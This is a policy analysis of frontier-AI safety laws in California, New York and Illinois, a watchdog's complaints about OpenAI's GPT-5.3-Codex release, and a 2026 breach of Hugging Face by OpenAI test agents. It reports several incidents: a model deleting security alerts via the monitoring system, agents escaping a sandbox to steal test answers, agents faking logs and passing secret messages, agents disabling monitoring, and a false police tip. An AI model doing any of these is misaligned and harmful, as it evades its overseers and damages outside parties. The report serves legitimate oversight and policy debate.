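New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished with SB 53. The New York bill was tougher in that it allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat offences, gave officials access to most redacted material and covered incidents that showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. It also differed in which models it covered, adding a condition that a model cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

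Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December, on condition that legislators rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement adopts California's definitions almost word for word, including the narrow definition of an incident, and drops the officials' right to see redacted material. Illinois followed with SB 315. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

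The table compares SB 53 with the final texts of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
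| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; fullest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Same thresholds |
| Framework | Must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them | Same wording as California |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it |
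| Imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Supervising office | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, for large developers |
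| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| First anonymised incident summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue over the main disclosure duties. The offices in New York and Illinois can themselves fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to register, and charge large developers for the cost of running the system. California's act has no such fee.

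New York's most important addition may be the power to make rules. Cal OES can adopt regulations that recognise equivalent federal reporting standards, but SB 53 gives it no general authority to fill gaps in the law. The New York office can write rules to implement the whole act and consider further reporting requirements, such as providing information after an incident or submitting frameworks directly. It could define "in detail", which would make a vague framework riskier there than in California. The office must also agree to any alternative timetable for internal-use summaries, which developers can choose for themselves under California's law.

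Illinois deals with verification more directly. From 2028, a large developer must pay an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with the framework and publication requirements. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents and recommend improvements in how the company ensures compliance, while the public and the state get a redacted report. The audits should help catch a company that breaks its promises, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether those promises would keep people safe.

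### Objections to state regulation

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 presented state laws as a patchwork. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the order told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", which it contrasted with "50 discordant" state ones. The courts have to settle the question of preemption that the order raised, but the practical complaint about a patchwork should be answered separately.

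So far the three laws are mostly consistent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared core template, and a developer can probably use one framework and one system card for all three. Incident reporting will be more awkward. Once all three reporting systems are running, the same event could require filings with separate offices in Sacramento, New York and Illinois, on two different deadlines. A careful company would presumably meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere, which would make California's 15-day deadline irrelevant for anyone covered by all three laws. The burden would grow if more states added their own registration forms and audits.

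All three states let developers meet some state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California and New York, this applies only to incident reporting. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of the whole act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. These clauses meet part of OpenAI's 2025 request, but they will have little effect until there is a federal standard strict enough to qualify.

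Critics also question the definition of a frontier model. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively harmless models, while too narrow a definition has its own dangers. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047 but then signed SB 53, which still relies on a computing threshold. SB 53 acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. It therefore requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend new definitions but can't adopt them.

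A threshold based on a model's capabilities would track danger more closely than one based on computing power. But a company can estimate before training how much computing power it will use, whereas it may not discover a dangerous capability until it tests the finished model. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can know in advance that the law applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Both considerations favour a simple computing threshold.

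The objection about innovation is harder to assess. At a hearing on SB 53, Republican Assembly member Diane Dixon asked how legislators could know that they wouldn't stifle it. The Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog, had estimated that the AI industry could add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030. That figure shows what the state might have at stake, but not what a disclosure law would cost. Wiener called the bill "very light touch" and argued that a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction. The direct cost is probably modest, because the law exempts smaller companies from its most demanding duties and large developers already publish similar documents. The Chamber of Commerce had objected more specifically to the requirement to explain redactions, and said that no disclosure at all would be preferable.

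### The first year and the proposals for change

Outsiders can't yet tell how well companies have complied with much of SB 53. They can compare the frameworks and system cards with the statute, as a watchdog group did when it accused OpenAI of a violation over GPT-5.3-Codex. But they can't see whether a company has filed its internal-use summaries, whether those summaries are any good, or which incidents it has reported. A lack of public information about incidents could mean that none met the statute's definition, that companies reported them in confidence, or that companies didn't report them. The first official totals, due in 2027, may make it slightly easier to tell which.

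The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, is the fullest study of how to implement SB 53. It defends the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy but waiting for proof leaves the public exposed. In its view, the law would ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence and helping government check it. The report treats several basic questions as open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

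Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and say that California also needs to build the capacity to evaluate models and check companies' claims, make sure that government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. The first two measures address the weaknesses in verification and incident reporting that the 2025 amendments left.

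The report's contributors are experts, but they aren't disinterested. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind the original "trust but verify" approach, has since moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the advisers, has moved to OpenAI, and Michael Chen, one of the writers, now works at Cal OES. The report discloses all three moves. They don't discredit its recommendations, two of which would increase scrutiny of the companies, but they show how few people know this field well.

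In 2026 Newsom went beyond SB 53 by signing SB 813, which sets up a system of state-recognised organisations to verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to be audited (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September Newsom ordered agencies to implement both laws faster and asked for recommendations on mandatory verification and emergency shutdowns.

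The recommendations came out on 18 November, with the announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They would have the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout development and deployment, and widen the duty to report incidents. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency or cap the use of AI to build its own successors. The announcement cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. SB 53 requires developers to report such a case only if it involved physical injury, catastrophic harm or the kind of deception described in the act.

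The proposals would restore the outside checks and shutdown requirements of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 and give the state powers beyond those in that bill. They would also end the reliance on standards that companies write for themselves. They are still only recommendations, and Moses notes that a California bill usually takes effect in the January after it passes. To move faster, legislators would have to pass an urgency bill by a two-thirds vote or use the state budget.

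## A watchdog's complaint: the Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, was the first watchdog group to publicly accuse a company of breaking SB 53. It made the accusation five weeks after the law took effect, against OpenAI, which had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation five days later.

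SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards it had promised for any model that good at hacking. The group could make this claim without a source inside the company because OpenAI had published both the promise and an account of what it had done.

### The promise and the system card

OpenAI made the promise in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends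 safeguards, and top management decides.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed all three of its warning tests. The framework lists four measures for a model at this level.

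| What the framework calls for at High | What OpenAI reported in the system card |
|---|---|
| Strong security controls | Access controls, hardened infrastructure and monitoring to protect the model's weights |
| Safeguards against misuse, for external deployment | Training to refuse harmful requests, automated monitoring of conversations, action against suspicious accounts, and identity checks for heavy users of risky functions |
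| Safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment | After-the-fact monitoring of internal use, with further safeguards in development |
| Contributions to cyberdefence | A trusted-access programme for defenders, and a free security tool for some open-source projects |

The dispute is about misalignment, when a model pursues something its developer doesn't want. A misaligned model with hacking skills could break out of its isolated environment or switch off the systems that monitor it. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months, but it checked their actions only afterward, so it could detect harm but not prevent it. The company conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

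### What "in conjunction with" meant

OpenAI answered that its framework didn't yet require these safeguards. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that readers might think any internal deployment of a High model needed misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

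The framework does use the words "in conjunction with," but in its description of the risk. OpenAI wrote that a model that had long-range autonomy and could bypass its controls might undermine the company's ability to manage every other danger. The next column, which lists the safeguards, calls for protection against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment without mentioning autonomy.

Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI. It lists arguments that a safeguards report can include to show that a misaligned model wouldn't cause severe harm, including that the model can't act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI should have written the report and argued the point there, with evidence for the Safety Advisory Group to assess. OpenAI instead reads the framework as requiring no report when a model lacks autonomy.

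OpenAI's reading does have some support in the framework, which calls its lists of safeguards "guidelines". Staff are also supposed to start with the plausible ways a particular deployment could cause severe harm and choose safeguards against those. If the internal danger arises only when a model is autonomous, safeguards against it do little for a model that isn't. A separate passage on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report on models with High capabilities, but it is unclear whether this applies to every High model or only to those that are also autonomous.

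Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that, from his reading of the relevant documents, the rule "doesn't look ambiguous." The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, so this would have been easy. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

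On the text alone, the Midas Project has the better case. OpenAI's version makes sense as a policy, but it depends on a condition missing from the list of safeguards, and the company pointed this out only on the day it released the model. SB 53's good-faith defence may not help OpenAI much, because it covers what a company says about its compliance, not a failure to follow the framework.

### Was the model autonomous?

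Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still needed to know that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test or settled threshold for this. It relied instead on proxy tests, such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

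Some results in the system card suggest considerable autonomy. In OpenAI's Cyber Range tests, models attack a simulated network. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, passed 8. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

In one scenario the model set off too many security alerts to finish its task. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. This shows the kind of skill that the framework warns about, but it isn't evidence that the model would act against its developer, because evading defences was part of the exercise. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model tried similar tricks without success, and the company recorded the scenario as a failure.

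The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found in testing that the model was still making progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes.

The best evidence for OpenAI comes from Irregular, a security company that tested the model before release. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. In other tests it often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found continuing weaknesses in long-horizon planning and in adapting to changing scenarios. In reply to the general claim, the Midas Project said that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

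Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this, partly because the company never said what score would have counted as too autonomous. OpenAI also applied a different standard of proof to each ability, assuming that the model had dangerous hacking skills because it couldn't rule them out, but that the model lacked autonomy because there was no evidence of it. Yet a model needs a good deal of autonomy to automate an entire cyberattack. OpenAI could reply that launching an attack unprompted takes more autonomy than completing one that a user has ordered. But with tests this weak, it would have been more consistent to be cautious about both abilities.

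### What the state did, and what the watchdog couldn't do

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI transparency, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since.

The state did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over a later cyberattack by the company's AI agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53. It does make a similar accusation, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

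The Midas Project can't bring a case, because only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. It can't make OpenAI hand over evidence either, although much of what an investigator would want probably exists. OpenAI committed in its framework to document the reports sent to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning. Those records could show whether anyone had read the rule OpenAI's way before the model was ready. The Midas Project also can't ask a regulator to rule on what the framework means, since Cal OES has no general power to interpret the law. The ambiguity will remain unless the attorney general goes to court.

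Legal powers don't guarantee access either. In the November lawsuit, the California Attorney General's Office complained that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

The watchdog could make an allegation specific enough for others to check. Anyone can compare the framework with the system card and decide who is right, which is rarely possible when a company promises only to act responsibly. The allegation also depended on OpenAI volunteering that its monitoring was inadequate for a safeguards report, that it had no good test for autonomy and that its own rule was unclear. A developer that left all of this out would have been much harder to accuse. Enforcement that relies on outsiders reading public documents may therefore fall hardest on the more candid companies, unless the law also sets a minimum level of detail.

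### How the promise changed

OpenAI kept to its interpretation. *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, published in March 2026, again reported no evidence of long-range autonomy. It cited TerminalBench and new evidence from monitoring models such as GPT-5.3-Codex at work inside the company, where OpenAI had seen only a limited ability to stay coherent and pursue a goal. Observations of real work are probably more informative than a benchmark, but outsiders can't check them.

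OpenAI had said it would make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the Preparedness Framework. On 28 May it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its official framework under SB 53. The new document sorts cyber risk into three tiers, and the middle one is defined much as High was before. But it replaces the disputed promise of misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment with a promise of "appropriate safety mitigations", and it covers internal use only "in some cases".

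When it announced the change, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The older promise may therefore still guide the company's work, but it would presumably be harder to enforce under SB 53 now that OpenAI has named another document as the one the law requires. A watchdog repeating the February complaint about a newer model would have no equally specific safeguard to check for.

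This is the kind of change to expect if precise promises create legal risk. But there is no evidence that the complaint caused it, and OpenAI said it made the change to show how its practices fit California and EU law.

### The second complaint

The new framework soon led to another allegation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project claimed in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. A loss-of-control assessment was also missing, because OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for that risk. OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it had complied.

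The complaint about tiers is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it doesn't clearly promise to publish each model's tier. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the document.

The complaint about loss of control is more serious. OpenAI states in the same document that it currently estimates how likely and how severe such a loss would be. Under SB 53, that estimate belongs in the risk summary due with each new model. Unless OpenAI published the estimate elsewhere, the company either left it out or didn't make one.

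Outsiders had used the older framework in a similar way that July, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical, and said the company was strengthening its monitoring and containment of models during training. Calvin and Johnston's concern about internal safeguards was clearly reasonable, though this later report doesn't prove them right about the July models.

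### Other trackers and scorecards

Other groups monitor company promises more broadly. In April 2025, ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* compared the new framework, which was then purely voluntary, with the previous version. The tracker credited OpenAI with fixing a "deeply confused" approach to misuse, but also listed what it thought was missing, such as a commitment to report incidents and stronger principles for protecting model weights, including from staff. A review like this can identify a weak promise before a company can break it, but it depends on one reader's view of what a good framework should contain.

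In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades based on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The best grade in either of the 2025 editions was a C+. The panel judges how good a company's safety practices are, whereas the Stanford transparency index awards points for disclosure. Judging the practices is closer to what the public wants to know, but it depends more on the panel's opinions.

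The institute isn't neutral. It campaigns for much stricter controls on AI, and much of its money came from a single donor, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Readers can allow for bias more easily in the Midas Project's complaints, which they can check against OpenAI's own words, than in a grade that combines dozens of judgements. But all these groups depend mainly on what companies choose to publish or tell them, so they are unlikely to discover an incident that a company keeps to itself.

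## An incident the law did not require anyone to report: the Hugging Face breach

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state because outsiders have no other dependable way to learn of them. The requirement faced its first big test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets. California's emergency office concluded that the law didn't require a report.

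### Who disclosed what, and when

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It had told law enforcement but didn't know which model was used in the attack.

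On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own models had breached Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills, for which the company had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in public products. The models left the closed test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI said a week later it had never meant to release. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the state's later estimate that about 700 agents were involved over roughly two and a half days, and reports Hugging Face's finding that they had accessed five customer datasets.

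OpenAI could have known about the breach earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May. The company opened a security incident on 5 July, but the leaders in charge of it didn't know how significant the earlier signs were. A security alert on 19 July led to a wider investigation, which connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's Office gives a different account in its lawsuit, writing that OpenAI claims to have learned of the loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

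The difference would matter if the incident had been reportable, because SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report. If discovery was on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August, two weeks after its public post. If it was on 5 July, the deadline would have passed a day before the post. If the signs in May counted as discovery, a report would have been due before the attack on Hugging Face began.

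Other companies had similar incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. Within days of OpenAI's post, Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that models from both companies had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems, and that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

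More cases came out in the autumn. Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company hadn't disclosed. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four nonprofits against five AI companies, cites press reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database, that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and that Anthropic's Claude got past a paywall around Georgia's vote counts.

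### Applying the definition

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the breach fits none of those three. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophe.

That leaves the deception category. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) goes through its elements. A model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

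Arnold and Llerena thought it was debatable whether the models had been deceptive. The models had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers. But they might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July there was no public evidence that they had tried to hide their actions. That evidence came on 26 August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published the results of an outside investigation. Mission Local reports that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deception than bypassing restrictions does, although it would still matter whether the false entries could mislead OpenAI's staff or monitors.

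Commentators disagree about the exception for evaluations. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exception covers a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that defeats the developer's controls, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment. KQED's own example of an earlier escape shows how a model can go beyond what it was asked to do. In April, an early Mythos model from Anthropic escaped from a closed system and sent a message back, as a researcher had requested. It then found a way to the wider internet, which the researcher apparently had not requested.

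Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest requirement to meet. Hugging Face suffered limited financial harm, far short of mass casualties. They also point out that almost any gain in capability increases the harm a model could do, so a loose reading of this requirement would cover nearly everything.

Still, there is a reasonable argument that the incident did show a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of that risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that escape their developer's control. Both had just happened, if on a small scale, and the element requires a higher risk rather than actual harm. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in July and a "warning shot" for the world in August, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that the incident revealed no material increase in risk. Its lawyers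 could reply that the statute ties the risk to the deception, so the faked logs, and not just the hack, would have to demonstrate the increase.

On the facts public in July, OpenAI had a defensible reason not to report. By the end of August the case for reporting was considerably stronger, though each element was still open to dispute. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that an incident report is meant to start an investigation, but under the law a company may need a long investigation first to establish whether its model deceived it or whether the risk has gone up.

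### What would have crossed the line

Small changes to the facts can produce a different answer. The table applies SB 53's definition to some hypothetical versions of the breach.

| Changed fact | Reportable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agents disrupt a clinic's computers and one patient suffers a minor injury | Yes | Loss of control that results in bodily injury |
| The agents cause $900 million in damage and hurt nobody | Not on that basis | Below the $1 billion threshold |
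| The agents cause $1.1 billion in damage and hurt nobody | Yes | A catastrophic risk has materialised |
| The agents post a frontier model's weights on a public website and hurt nobody | Not on that basis | Access to weights counts only if death or injury results |
| During ordinary work, a model sends its monitors false records to hide an attack on a power grid | Probably | Deception, outside a test, with an obvious route to catastrophe |
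| A model sends its monitors false records in a test of whether it will do so | No, unless harm follows | The exception for evaluations applies |

The results are odd in places. A sprained wrist makes a loss of control reportable, but $900 million in losses doesn't.

A later disclosure may fit the deception category better than the Hugging Face breach did. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If they did so during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations wouldn't apply. The state would still have to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report.

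### The state's answer

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, so the evidence of faked logs was not yet public.

A spokesperson for the office later defended the law itself, telling Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to force AI companies to report "every cybersecurity incident". That is reasonable for ordinary crimes, since the state has little use under this law for a report each time someone steals an AI company's customer list. But in this case a frontier developer's own models attacked an outside company without being instructed to, and few events seem to give a frontier AI law a better reason to cover them.

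At the same hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident.

A compulsory report would have added little in this case, because OpenAI's public post of 21 July contained more than the few basic facts that SB 53 requires in a report. The lack of a reporting requirement matters more when a company prefers to say nothing.

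### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked in a LinkedIn post for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web, OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

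The Hugging Face breach would meet that definition. A false tip to the police probably wouldn't, because it involves no security controls, and neither would an attack confined to OpenAI's own network. Press accounts of the request describe a duty to monitor for incidents but don't mention a wider duty to report them to the state.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and several critics doubted its motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, who said that costly monitoring rules could create a "moat" around established companies, though he accepted that the rules might also be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it warned Newsom that young firms, unlike large ones, often couldn't absorb compliance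 costs.

The argument that regulation protects large developers from smaller competitors is weaker than it sounds as long as SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers. It would be stronger if legislators extended the monitoring duty to smaller developers, as Kimura had in mind.

Business Insider's Pranav Dixit suggested another motive, that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for holding them back. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", given how it had behaved at the time. But he welcomed the request, because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers. Whatever OpenAI's motive, legislators probably give more weight to an admission from the developer than to the same point from an advocacy group.

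The request came too late in the year, in the last days of the legislative session. The session had ended by 4 September, when *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here's what they passed* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported on it. No amendment like the one OpenAI wanted seems to have passed, and Newsom's recommendations of 18 November still treated a wider reporting duty as something for the state to enact.

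### How the attorney general acted anyway

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, didn't need a reportable incident to investigate, and he announced a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), released the next day. The subpoena sought details of the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that a coalition of 15 states had demanded transparency from the company, but these states had less leverage because a demand doesn't compel disclosure.

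Bonta sued on 16 November under two much broader laws, neither of which depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In its fraud argument, the state contends that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that the company tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. Public nuisance law protects rights that a community shares, and the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

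OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint. The state therefore learned of more than 50 undisclosed incidents through its investigation. Some may have been trivial, but outsiders can't judge because, according to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

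OpenAI denies hiding the problem. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the breach.

General laws have drawbacks as a substitute for a reporting duty. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum fine under SB 53 for failing to report a single incident. The court might count the violations differently, and the orders the state wants, including one to give up profits from the practices, could cost OpenAI far more. But the court must first decide whether OpenAI's statements were deceptive and whether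 careless testing can be a public nuisance. The suit also came four months after the breach, and only because the public already knew about it.

The nonprofits' lawsuit also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and asks for court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. As private plaintiffs, the nonprofits must also show that the conduct cost them money or property.

### Possible repairs and their costs

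Arnold and Llerena would start by lowering the threshold for reporting. Developers would report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The grounds for reporting would also expand to include events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. Because the reports would be short, Arnold and Llerena think the category can be broad, with heavier duties reserved for the most serious cases.

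A broad category would produce many reports. By OpenAI's figures, that company alone would have had more than 80 incidents to report, and the nonprofits' complaint refers to press reports of thousands across the industry. A small office could miss the serious ones. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies report less urgent events periodically, and letting them send a simple notice during an emergency and the details afterwards. A trigger based on visible facts would also help, because a company can establish that its model entered someone else's system without permission much sooner than it can establish deception or a change in catastrophic risk. OpenAI's proposed definition comes close to such a trigger and could be used for reporting as well as monitoring.

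Even a prompt report wouldn't contain much under the present rules. Among the questions that Arnold and Llerena think officials should be able to ask are:

- How hard was it for the models to get out, and what instructions and incentives did they have?
- How long did the company take to detect the breach, stop it and warn those affected?
- Had it seen similar behaviour before?
- Is any of the harm continuing, and under what conditions will testing resume?

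OpenAI's own reports answered some of these questions, but the outside investigators had agreed not to examine others. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to investigate serious cases and to make rules as the technology changes. New York's new office will have that rulemaking power, but Cal OES lacks it. Companies would have less certainty, because an agency could change their duties without a new law, and agencies would have more work.

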